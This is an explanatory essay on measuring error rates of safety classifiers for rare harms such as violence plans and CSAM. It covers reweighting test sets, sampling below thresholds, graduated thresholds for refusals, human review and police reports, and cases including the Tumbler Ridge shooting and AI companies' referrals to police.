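Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block attempts to get dangerous information out of its chatbot Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has two stages. In a month-long trial on live traffic, a first check that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a more careful classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries.

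These are measured rates, not guaranteed ceilings, but they show a convenient way to cap false positives without labeling which queries are innocent. Every wrongly refused query counts toward the total refusal rate, so when nearly all traffic is innocent, that total is practically an upper limit on the false positive rate.

The two stages also operate at very different points. Per million queries, about 55,000 go to the second check, which the user need not notice, and about 500 (0.05%) end in a refusal. If refusals were independent and nearly all wrong, a user with 3,000 innocent queries a year would have almost an 80% chance of at least one wrong refusal. That is a tolerable nuisance, but a 0.05% rate of police reports would be 50 times the 0.001% rate that already gives a heavy user a 3% chance of an accusation each year.

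### When the missed harm is very bad

A reasonable objection to a fixed cap is that it stays the same however bad the missed harm would be. Suppose the cap puts the likelihood-ratio cutoff at 1,000, and a wave of copycat attacks then raises the base rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The weakest case the system flags now has a 9% probability of harm instead of 1%, so the system ignores people who are 8% likely to be planning an attack. A company that had instead chosen a 1% threshold by weighing missed attacks against false accusations would lower the cutoff to about 100. Keeping the cutoff at 1,000 implies that a missed attack is as bad as 10 false accusations, down from 100, although the attacks are no less deadly.

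But weighing the harms of each error has an equally serious problem when the stakes are extreme. If a company decides that a missed massacre is 10,000 times as bad as a false accusation, this method would have it act on any probability above 0.01%. The coarse detector from the earlier example exceeds that threshold because 0.09% of its flags are right, so the company would report about 10,000 innocent people to find nine plans. A cap on false accusations prevents this, however bad the company judges a missed massacre to be.

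Where missing a harm is clearly the worse error, the company can cap the misses instead. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015) did this for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*. They set a 5% cap on the share of high-risk patients labelled low-risk. Their method missed 3.8% of these patients on average, while three standard methods missed between 31% and 60%. In exchange, their method wrongly labelled 76% of the low-risk patients as high-risk.

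Tong and colleagues capped missed harms in data on state-led mass killings, which began in only 60 of 6,365 cases. For each possible cap, they plotted a band showing the probable range of the false alarm rate. From this, they concluded that a 20% cap on missed killings would be reasonable for someone who could accept false alarms in up to 40% of the cases in which no mass killing began. At those rates, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable for choosing which countries researchers watch, but it would be indefensible for deciding whom to arrest.

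A company that prefers to cap false accusations can still calculate the trade-off its cap implies. In the example with four kinds of conversation, a cap of 0.001% meant refusing to flag four more innocents to catch one more plan. Doubling the cap to 0.002% would let the company flag the conversations that praise an attacker and raise recall from 50% to 75%. Beyond that point, catching each further plan would mean flagging about 400,000 more innocents. Two people could disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how bad a missed attack is and still both choose 0.002%. Real scores fall off more gradually, so the choice will usually be less clear, but the company can make the same calculation for any cap.

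## How can errors be measured when almost every case is innocent?

A company can certify an upper limit on its false positive rate using only innocent cases. To measure precision and recall, it also needs harmful cases, and a random sample of its own traffic will contain almost none. Developers therefore usually test on collections in which harmful cases are common, often half of the total. If the test cases are realistic, the measured recall and false positive rate also apply to real traffic, but precision and F1 must be recalculated for the share of real cases that are harmful.

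### Reweighting a test set that is half harmful

Suppose a test set contains 500 harmful and 500 innocent conversations, and the coarse detector from the earlier examples flags 450 of the harmful ones and 5 of the innocent ones. Its precision on the test is 450/455, or 98.9%, and its F1 is 0.94.

To convert these figures, we weight each test case by the number of real conversations it stands for. In a million conversations with ten real plans, the 500 harmful test cases stand for the ten plans, so each counts as 0.02. The 500 innocent ones stand for the other 999,990 conversations, so each counts as about 2,000. With these weights, the 450 correct flags become 9 and the 5 false ones become about 10,000. Precision falls to 0.09% and F1 to 0.002.

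The weights also magnify the noise. Five false flags out of 500 are compatible with an actual false positive rate between 0.3% and 2.3%, or 3,300 to 23,000 innocent people flagged per million conversations. If the detector had flagged no innocent test cases, its precision on the test set would have been 100%, but its actual false positive rate could still be 0.6%, which would make its precision in use 0.15%.

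A single weight for all innocent cases is also too crude if the test overrepresents the difficult ones. Suppose researchers wrote 250 of the 500 innocent conversations to look suspicious, and all five false flags are among those 250. If only 1% of real innocent conversations look that suspicious, they will produce about 200 false flags per million, and precision will be about 4% if the detector never flags ordinary conversations. But finding no flags among 250 ordinary conversations is still consistent with a false-flag rate of 1.2%, which would add nearly 12,000 false flags. Running the detector on real traffic and counting the flags would narrow this uncertainty, because ordinary conversations are plentiful there.

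### Offline and online tests of OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that scores images for signs of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It is meant for new images, which companies can't find by matching them against known ones. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card describing the classifier's training, tests and weaknesses. It is the first model card for any CSAM classifier, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which builds free software for safety teams.

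The card separates offline evaluation, on stored images with known labels, from online evaluation, on real traffic. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American reporting hotline, gave OpenAI access to data from past cases for training and testing. ROOST notes that OpenAI uses part of the card to explain why precision can differ greatly between a held-out test set and real traffic. The base rate alone is enough to cause this. Real uploads also include baby photos, medical pictures and swimwear adverts in proportions that no test set is likely to match.

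OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second claim follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 48% fewer flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.92. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, its precision was 10%. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, giving a precision of about 19%.

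The same 48% can describe very different improvements in how the tool treats innocent users, depending on the old precision:

| Old precision | New precision | Innocent images among 1,000 old flags | Innocent images among 520 new flags | Fall in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 990 | 510 | 48% |
| 10% | 19% | 900 | 420 | 53% |
| 50% | 96% | 500 | 20 | 96% |

Readers can therefore infer little about the share of flags that are right from a doubling of precision. But it does mean that reviewers would look at about half as many images for the same result, which matters a lot to people whose job is to look at images of child abuse.

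The card also covers how OpenAI selected the version it launched. A comparison like the one above is more useful for choosing between versions than an offline F1, because it counts the flags each version needs to find roughly the same number of abusive images on the traffic where the classifier will run. A version with a slightly higher F1 on a test where half the images are harmful could easily produce twice as many flags on real uploads, because the test gives so little weight to false positives. However, the 48% came from an initial evaluation on ChatGPT uploads and may not hold for other services, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026).

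#### Why the partners' figures don't compare

Three companies tested the classifier before its release. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

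The 72% and 25% figures can't be compared directly as precision, because fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags. If invideo AI had 1,000 flags and 250 were correct, the 200 with the highest scores could easily include 144 correct ones, which is also 72%. The outcomes also differ, since a reviewer can confirm an image without the company banning anyone, and a company can ban a user for something else the review found. fal counted only new material, so a correct flag on a known image might not have counted as a success.

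Base rates alone could explain the whole gap. A precision of 72% means odds of 2.6 to 1 that a flag is correct, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3, which is a 7.7-fold difference. If both companies used the same classifier and threshold, abusive images would only have to be about eight times as common at fal to produce this gap. SafetyKit's 90% isn't comparable with these figures because it is the recall for one kind of material.

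Comparable figures would need a common test set, which is hard to arrange because possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most places. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) notes that US law forbids the company even to try to break its own safeguards using simulated CSAM. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, propose closed evaluation servers. A trusted body such as NCMEC would keep a verified test set, run the models developers submit, and return only the results. This seems the best available way to compare recall between providers, though each company would still have to reweight precision for its own traffic.

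### Recall and the cases that nobody reviews

OpenAI could compare its two tools without knowing how many abusive images there were. If both tools scored the same uploads and found the same number of abusive images, their recall was the same, though it could have been 90% or 30%.

Finding out which requires someone to review cases that neither tool flagged, and usually nobody does. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account that expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". This is a sensible way to use reviewers' time and protect users' privacy, but it means that every harmful case in the review queue was flagged, so recall calculated from the queue is always 100%.

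Hotline statistics don't supply the missing total either. ROOST notes that they reflect how much companies detect and report, not how much abuse there is. The statistics also don't count distinct harms, because one user or image can lead to several reports, as OpenAI explained in its child safety report for the first half of 2025.

Recall measured on a labelled test set is probably too high, because the harmful cases in the set are ones that somebody has already caught. Harmful cases that escape notice probably look different from these.

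#### Sampling below the threshold

The direct remedy is to review some unflagged cases. A simple random sample won't work. If the coarse detector misses one plan in a million conversations, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random unflagged conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Stratified sampling does better by dividing the unflagged cases into bands by score and reviewing a larger share of the high bands, where missed harms are more likely. Within each band,

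estimated harms = harms found × (cases in the band / cases reviewed)

and the recall estimate is the number of flagged harms divided by the estimated total across all bands.

Suppose a company has 10 million conversations and its reviewers can read 8,000 of them:

| Score band | Conversations | Reviewed | Plans found | Each reviewed case stands for | Estimated plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
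| Just below the threshold | 1,800 | 900 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Middle | 98,000 | 4,900 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Lowest | 9,900,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,950 | 0 |

The estimated total is 100 plans, of which the system flagged 60, so estimated recall is 60%.

Now suppose the reviewers had found one plan in the lowest band. It would count as 4,950 plans and raise the total to 5,050, so this one conversation out of 8,000 would lower estimated recall from 60% to 1.2%.

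The method is correct on average only if cases like that one stay in the sample, even when they look like flukes. If the lowest band really holds five plans, the sample has about one chance in 1,000 of including one of them. If it does, the company will estimate 4,950 plans in that band, nearly 1,000 times too many. Otherwise it will estimate none. The average over many samples is five, but no single sample gives an estimate close to five.

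Finding no plans in a sample also doesn't show that the lowest band contains none. If reviewers find none in 2,000 conversations, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or nearly 15,000 plans in the band. Only outside knowledge rules out such an absurdly high number of planned attacks. To show by sampling alone, with 95% confidence, that the band holds fewer than ten plans, reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million conversations and find no plans.

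Dividing the reviews among the bands more efficiently helps only a little. Jerzy Neyman's allocation rule gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of reviews. It samples each band in proportion to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of harmful cases in the band. If the three unflagged bands hold 20, 20 and 5 missed plans, over 80% of the reviews go to the lowest band. The estimated total still has a standard error of about 98, when the true total is 45.

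The company can measure recall reasonably well down to a certain score. In the example, it could report that the system flagged an estimated 60% of the plans outside the lowest band, and that it has no useful estimate for the lowest band. Even the 60% is uncertain, because the middle band's estimate comes from a single plan. That plan could represent as many as 110, which would lower the 60% to about 31%.

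Recall can also be estimated from harms that came to light in some other way. If relatives or the police identified 20 people who had discussed real plans with the chatbot, and the system had flagged 12 of them, estimated recall is again 60%. This doesn't require reading millions of private conversations, but it assumes that the plans relatives notice are as hard for the detector to spot as the rest, which is doubtful. Someone who talks openly about an attack is likely to be easier for both relatives and the detector to notice, so the estimate will tend to be too high.

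### Few positives and disagreeing reviewers

Twelve out of 20 is a recall of 60% with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Rare harms nearly always produce intervals like this, because the width depends on the number of harmful cases and not on the millions of innocent ones. The same goes for a recall of 90%:

| Harmful cases | Flagged | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 56% to 99.7% |
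| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

SafetyKit's 90% could belong on any of these rows, and the rows would justify very different levels of trust. At ten plans per million conversations, even the middle row would require finding every plan in 10 million conversations.

These intervals assume the labels are right. François and colleagues point out that reliable labels for child safety need experts, and experts don't always agree. Suppose two reviewers read the 200 flagged conversations in the example. Both see a real plan in 50 of them, and only one sees a plan in another 20. Precision is then 25% if a plan needs two votes and 35% if it needs one. A company should publish both numbers, since an average would hide how much precision depends on the definition of a plan.

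Mistaken labels distort the estimates far more below the threshold than above it, because the base-rate fallacy applies to the reviewer as well as the detector. A very good reviewer might still wrongly see a plan in one of every 1,000 innocent conversations. That would produce an average of two false reports among the 2,000 conversations sampled from the lowest band. Each sampled conversation represents 4,950, so the company would estimate 9,900 missed plans that don't exist and a recall of 0.6%.

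Every apparent harm from a low band therefore needs a second reviewer who knows neither the score nor the first verdict. Agreement rates are a poor check on this process, because two reviewers who each mark two of the 2,000 conversations as plans, but never the same ones, still agree on 99.8% of the conversations.

### Harms that the intervention prevents

Errors are easier to measure for abusive images than for conversations about violence, because an expert can judge the image itself. Whether a person talking about violence meant it often becomes clear only later, and the intervention may change what happens.

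The same 200 flagged conversations include 60 real plans, and another 40 plans fall below the threshold. If every plan would lead to an attack without intervention, and intervening stops half of the flagged ones, 30 attacks follow from the flagged conversations and 40 from the unflagged ones. An analyst who labels cases by what happened next will calculate a precision of 15% instead of 30%, and a recall of 43% instead of 60%. Both figures fall further as the intervention stops more attacks, and reach zero if it stops them all.

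Recall can also look too high, because investigators examine flagged people closely and find wrongdoing they would have missed in anyone else. Punishments are an even worse label. For instance, invideo AI's bans were decisions the company made after a flag. A company that banned everyone it flagged could report that 100% of its flags led to bans, even if some of those people were innocent.

The intervention can also remove the evidence needed to settle a doubtful case. Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT now responds to attempts to find abusive material by showing a warning, removing the conversation and pausing the account for 24 hours. If the user never tries again, the warning may have worked, or the user may never have had bad intent.

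It is therefore better to label what a conversation contained when the system made its decision, using reviewers who don't know what happened afterwards. These labels measure only how well the detector recognises apparent plans, but the intervention can't distort them. To learn whether intervening helps, a company can compare people who scored just above the threshold with people who scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that the system acted on only one of them. This could work for something fairly common, such as repeated attempts to find abusive images. Planned attacks are too rare for this comparison, and randomly leaving half of the apparent attackers alone as a control group would be unconscionable.

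### One threshold and unequal recall

An overall recall figure can also hide large differences between groups of victims. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the card's results by race. The main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Its miss rate was therefore 38.7% for images tagged as Black, which is 2.5 to 4 times the 9.7% to 15.5% for the other groups. ROOST notes that performance was also weaker on images of the youngest children.

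Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 61% and 84.5% recall unless the group was tiny. Even with only 100 images, a measured recall of 61% would have a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 71%, well below 84.5%.

A single shared threshold can produce this result if one group's harmful images tend to score lower, because more of them then fall below it. If the scores in every group followed a bell curve with the same spread, a shift of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations would produce the whole gap. Too few training images of Black children, poor lighting, or errors in judging a child's age could cause such a shift. The test images tagged as Black might also differ in other ways, such as being less explicit.

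Rodriguez and colleagues write that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected *if* the test set represents real cases, and they note that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance. They want OpenAI to investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They also credit it for publishing the gap, since no other provider has released figures that would show whether its classifier is any better. Their assessment seems fair, but it isn't fully independent. One of its five writers, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to build the new classifier into ROOST's software in time for the launch.

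Whether a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group is a good fix depends on how that group's innocent images score. Suppose innocent images score alike in all groups, and the common threshold flags 0.1% of them. Lowering the threshold by 0.73 standard deviations for images of Black children would raise recall from 61.3% to 84.5%. It would also flag about 0.9% of innocent images of Black children, nine times as many as before, and many of those would be ordinary family photos. If innocent images of Black children instead score lower by the same amount as the abusive ones, the lower threshold would equalise both error rates across groups. Recall by group can't distinguish these situations, so a company also needs the false positive rate for each group, measured on real uploads.

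Errors on innocent images can differ between groups too. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia tested three widely used detectors of sexual images and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. Setting a separate threshold for each racial group would require the system to guess a child's race from a photograph, which adds another source of error. Retraining the classifier on more representative images is slower, but it can raise recall for Black children without flagging more of their families.

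## How should thresholds differ between refusing, escalating and reporting to the police?

A chatbot company can set a separate threshold on the same score for each action it might take. An innocent user loses a few seconds to an unneeded helpline number, but an unneeded police visit can be frightening or even dangerous, so reporting to the police requires much stronger evidence. A detector's score is hardly ever enough evidence by itself, so people usually read the conversation before anyone calls the police.

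### A threshold for each step

The cost rule from earlier compares intervening with doing nothing. When several interventions are available, the company should compare each step with the milder one before it, and take the next step only if

odds of harm > extra harm to an innocent user / extra harm prevented if the plan is real

Suppose a company counts all harm in units of one unneeded gentle response, such as a helpline number that interrupts a crime story. These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold for most plausible ones:

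| Step | Extra harm to an innocent user | Extra harm prevented if the plan is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle response | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Human review | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Police report | 100,000 | 1,900,000 | 5% |

The threshold for a police report is 500 times the threshold for a gentle response. The 0.05% threshold for human review is based only on what a reviewer can do without the police, such as closing the account. It should be lower, because review also makes a later report more accurate.

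A harsher step doesn't always need a higher threshold. Suppose that closing an account does 500 units of harm if the user is innocent and prevents only 1,000 if the user is dangerous, because a determined user would open another account. The threshold for closing it would be 33%, well above the 5% for a police report. Judged purely as protection against an attack, closing the account alone would never be the best choice, because any user who met the threshold for closure would also meet the threshold for a report.

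OpenAI's own steps are similarly graduated. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that reviewers can dismiss a flagged case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. The company has since added milder steps. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. OpenAI alerts parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

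A company without calibrated probabilities can give each step its own cap on false positives. For an innocent person who has 3,000 conversations a year, allowing one unneeded gentle response a month means a false positive rate of 0.4%, and allowing a stranger to read one conversation a year means a rate of about 0.03%. A police report would need the rate from the earlier example, about one in 30 million, which is far lower than any published detector has demonstrated.

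### What human review adds

Suppose a detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% screens the usual million conversations, ten of which contain real plans. It sends about 10,000 conversations to human reviewers, including an average of 9.5 with real plans. Suppose also that the reviewers report 90% of the real plans and 0.1% of the innocent conversations they see.

| | Reviewers report 0.1% of innocents | Reviewers report 1% of innocents |
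|---|---|---|
| Conversations read | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Real plans reported | 8.55 | 8.55 |
| Innocent conversations reported | 10 | 100 |
| Precision of the reports | 46% | 8% |

The rates of the two stages multiply, so recall is 95% × 90%, or 85.5%, and the false positive rate is 1% × 0.1%, or 0.001%. Together, a mediocre detector and a careful reviewer do nearly as well as the more accurate detector from the first example.

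The second column shows what happens if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the detector. The 10,000 innocent conversations they read are the ones that look most like real plans, and a violent rap lyric that the detector wrongly flagged may well fool a reviewer too. If reviewers report 1% of these conversations, false reports rise from 10 to 100.

This makes it easy to overrate the reviewers. A company that tests them on ordinary conversations might measure an error rate of 0.1% or lower when their rate on flagged conversations is 1%. The multiplication works only if the second rate comes from cases that passed the first stage. To measure that rate, the company can mix flagged conversations with known answers into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. Hiding the score also seems wise, because a reviewer who sees "97%" is likely to lean towards agreeing.

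Review also takes a lot of time. At five minutes each, 10,000 conversations take about 830 hours, or roughly 100 working days. Reviewers see a real plan only about once in every 1,050 conversations, so their attention will probably slip at times. A lower review threshold also lengthens the queue, so urgent cases wait longer unless reviewers start with the highest-scoring conversations.

Most of the privacy loss also happens at this stage. For every real plan they report, reviewers read about 1,170 innocent conversations. An innocent user with 3,000 conversations a year could expect strangers to read about 30 of them. Raising the threshold for police reports wouldn't change that number.

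Companies sometimes add a third stage, in which managers approve or reject the reviewers' recommendations. This stage can't raise recall, because it can only remove cases. If managers approve 70% of the genuine cases that reach them, recall falls from 85.5% to about 60%. That could be worthwhile if they also reject nearly all the false ones, but a company can only know whether they do by measuring the managers' errors as well as those at earlier stages.

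### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and that some recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it, applying what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold". OpenAI banned the account, but Van Rootselaar then opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

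On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured.

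People disagree about how clear the warning was. Victims allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia, which sued the company in September, argues that "one telephone call" to the national police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

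Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She said that OpenAI had loosened its criteria in the months before the letter. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence. She said that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and periodic checks of the automated detection thresholds.

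The detector flagged the account in June 2025, so a lower threshold on its score would have changed nothing at that point, though it might have helped with the second account. The miss happened at the last step, where people applied a much stricter test. Counting the case only as a missed harm hides where the miss happened and could lead a company to loosen the wrong threshold.

The case probably went unreported largely because the threat had to be "imminent". The attack came eight months after the flag, so the leaders could have been right that nothing was imminent and still have missed a future killer. Imminence is a sensible test for deciding whether to send officers tonight but a poor one for deciding whether somebody should look into a teenager's plans, and a company with only one kind of referral has to use the same test for both.

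Banning the account also seems to have achieved little. Van Rootselaar kept talking to ChatGPT, and the company no longer knew that this was the user its staff had worried about. This resembles the case above, where a ban does too little to make sense on its own.

#### What looser criteria can cost

An invented example shows what is at stake in changing such criteria. Suppose that people with real plans mention the target, the means and the timing half the time each, and that innocent people whose conversations reach reviewers mention each one 10% of the time. Suppose also that the three are independent. In the million conversations above, reviewers see 9.5 real plans and about 10,000 innocent conversations:

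| Rule for reporting | Real plans reported | Innocent conversations reported |
|---|---|---|
| All three details | 1.2 | 10 |
| At least two of the three | 4.8 | 280 |

The looser rule catches four times as many plans but results in reports on 28 times as many innocent people, or about 76 more innocent people for each extra plan caught. Someone might accept that if police handled each report with a quiet phone call. Under the assumptions in the first table, which allow 19 false reports per real one, 76 would be far too many.

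OpenAI's new criteria rely on expert judgement, so their drawbacks may be very different from these. But O'Leary's statement that the company would now report this account doesn't show what those drawbacks are, because any sufficiently loose rule would catch the case that prompted it. A more informative test would be to apply the new criteria to every account that OpenAI banned for violence in June 2025 and count how many the company would now report.

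### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but it has not said how many users or conversations they came from. Rijo points out that it also did not disclose the countries, the outcomes or a figure for an earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria led to more reports.

The referral count puts an upper limit on the number of mistaken referrals. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Even if every referral was a mistake, an innocent user's chance of being referred that quarter was about one in 4.5 million, which is fairly reassuring for someone worried about false accusations.

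The count isn't enough to calculate precision, since 20 or 190 of the referrals might have concerned real plans. It is also weak evidence about recall. If ChatGPT handled 100 million conversations a day and one in 100,000 involved a real plan, as in the running example, there would have been about 92,000 plans that quarter. Recall would then be only 0.2% even if 200 referrals were correct. Either real plans are much rarer than one in 100,000, which seems likely, or OpenAI reports hardly any of them.

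A higher count next quarter would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from a lower threshold, a better detector, more users or more people planning violence.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet. He was therefore arrested around June 20, so the referral presumably came before the quarter OpenAI was counting. His lawyer denies his guilt. The referral may have been a very good one, but we can't tell from one example, chosen by the company, how often referrals are right.

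OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American child-exploitation hotline in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as its referrals over violence. Governments sent the company only 28 emergency requests for user data in the same six months. So when ChatGPT conversations about violence reach the police, it may usually be because OpenAI decided to send them, which makes its criteria more important.

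OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't said which figures it will contain. The most useful would be the number of automated flags, human reviews, bans and referrals, and what the police found. Police findings are an imperfect measure of who was dangerous, but they would show whether most referrals uncovered a weapon or nothing at all.

### A joke and a diary

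Anthropic has also reported users to the police. In August 2026, a man told its chatbot Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and contacted the San Francisco police (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). The man told a newspaper that he had been joking. By September 4, police had neither arrested nor charged him.

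On September 26, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read and reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. Prosecutors charged her with a felony. She said she used AI like a diary.

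It is tempting to count the August report as a false positive and the September one as a true positive. But the answer depends on what counts as a harmful case:

| What makes a case harmful | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation contains an explicit threat | yes | yes |
| The user meant it | he says no | unclear |
| The user would have attacked | unknown | unknown |

Both reports were correct by the first definition, but nobody knows whether they were correct by the third, and the reports themselves may have changed what happened. The man's claim that he was joking is weak evidence that he had no plan, because a real attacker would have good reason to say the same. If 95% of jokers and 80% of real planners would say they were joking, the claim multiplies the odds of a real plan by about 0.84. The woman's explanation is even weaker evidence, since people can write real plans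 in a diary.

The felony charge doesn't settle the matter either. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026), the law covers written threats to kill or to carry out a mass shooting, if the sender makes them in a way that another person may view. On that description, she could be guilty without having planned an attack. Her case might depend on whether a message to a chatbot counts as viewable by another person. A reviewer did read hers, but she may not have expected that.

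A company should therefore say which definition its precision figures use. Anthropic could truthfully claim 100% precision on explicit threats in these two cases, even though neither has produced evidence that an attack was prevented.

Brinsa writes that the man in the August case sent his messages on a Friday afternoon and that Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Nearly four days is a long time to wait if the company thought an attack was imminent; otherwise, it was applying a looser test than imminence. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm, which gives outsiders little idea of how likely the harm must be before the company reports it.

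Another difficulty is that Anthropic was judging a threat against its own chief executive. In December, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* described a third case, in which a man in South Korea threatened the company's headquarters. Anthropic gave his data to the FBI, and in the operation that followed, police found no dangerous materials. Threats against the company may simply get more press coverage than other threats. Still, a company will naturally worry more about missing an attack when its own staff are the target, so someone without that interest should check that it applies the same threshold to threats against everyone else.

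### Should companies report more, or less?

Public pressure after Tumbler Ridge has mostly been for more reports. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canadians expect companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The argument is strong when the missed harm is a school shooting, because most people would accept quite a few police visits to innocent people to stop the murder of eight.

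Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, suggests requiring companies to report serious threats to a central tipline, where experts would decide which ones should go to the police. The proposal is modeled on the American system for reporting child exploitation. American law allows companies to tell the police about an emergency but doesn't require it, whereas the European Union requires large platforms to report serious threats to life.

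The tipline would give companies a step between banning a user and calling the police, which seems to have been missing in June 2025. A company's public relations staff would also no longer make the final decision. The danger is that penalties could encourage over-reporting. The child-exploitation law fines companies for failing to report. If a company is fined for misses but never for false reports, its cheapest policy is to send everything remotely suspicious, and the experts would have to review the 10,000 conversations per million. Van Dort also concedes that a tipline law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat wasn't clearly imminent.

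One argument for reporting fewer users to the police is that a report can harm an innocent person. OpenAI has argued that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrive unannounced, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the plaintiffs' law firm. Van Dort notes that a startled person's reaction to the police can also escalate into serious harm. People in a mental health crisis would presumably be at particular risk, and they are probably common among users who tell a chatbot about violent thoughts.

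Boguslaw, writing in *The American Prospect*, objects to the whole approach as "pre-crime" policing without due process. He notes that Anthropic also tracks people its security staff consider worrying and watches for protests near its executives. He adds that Anthropic reported the August user but refused to show the police his messages, citing internal policy. Withholding them is hard to defend once the company has accused him, even if it may look like a way to protect his privacy. Officers who can't read the messages can't easily tell a joke from a threat, so the user loses a second opinion. In the Brazilian case, the farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over his client's words without ChatGPT's replies. A report should probably include enough of the conversation for the police to reach their own view.

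Both arguments count against a very low threshold for calling the police. They have less force against milder steps, such as a call from a trained counsellor or a message to a trusted contact. Companies that can only ban a user or report them to the police will make worse decisions at any threshold than companies that also have options in between.

### Learning from a single terrible miss

The two-stage system above misses one or two plans in every ten, and a company that runs any such system for long enough will eventually miss a terrible one. Missing an attack like Tumbler Ridge shows only that recall is below 100%, which was already known. It doesn't by itself justify the obvious response of lowering the threshold until the system would have caught that attack.

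Choosing a threshold also requires knowing how many innocent people looked the same. If three other users wrote much the same things in June 2025, OpenAI should clearly have reported all four. If 30,000 did, reporting all of them might have caused more harm than it prevented, and the company would have needed some other way to tell them apart. O'Leary's letter doesn't give this number, which is the most important missing fact about the case.

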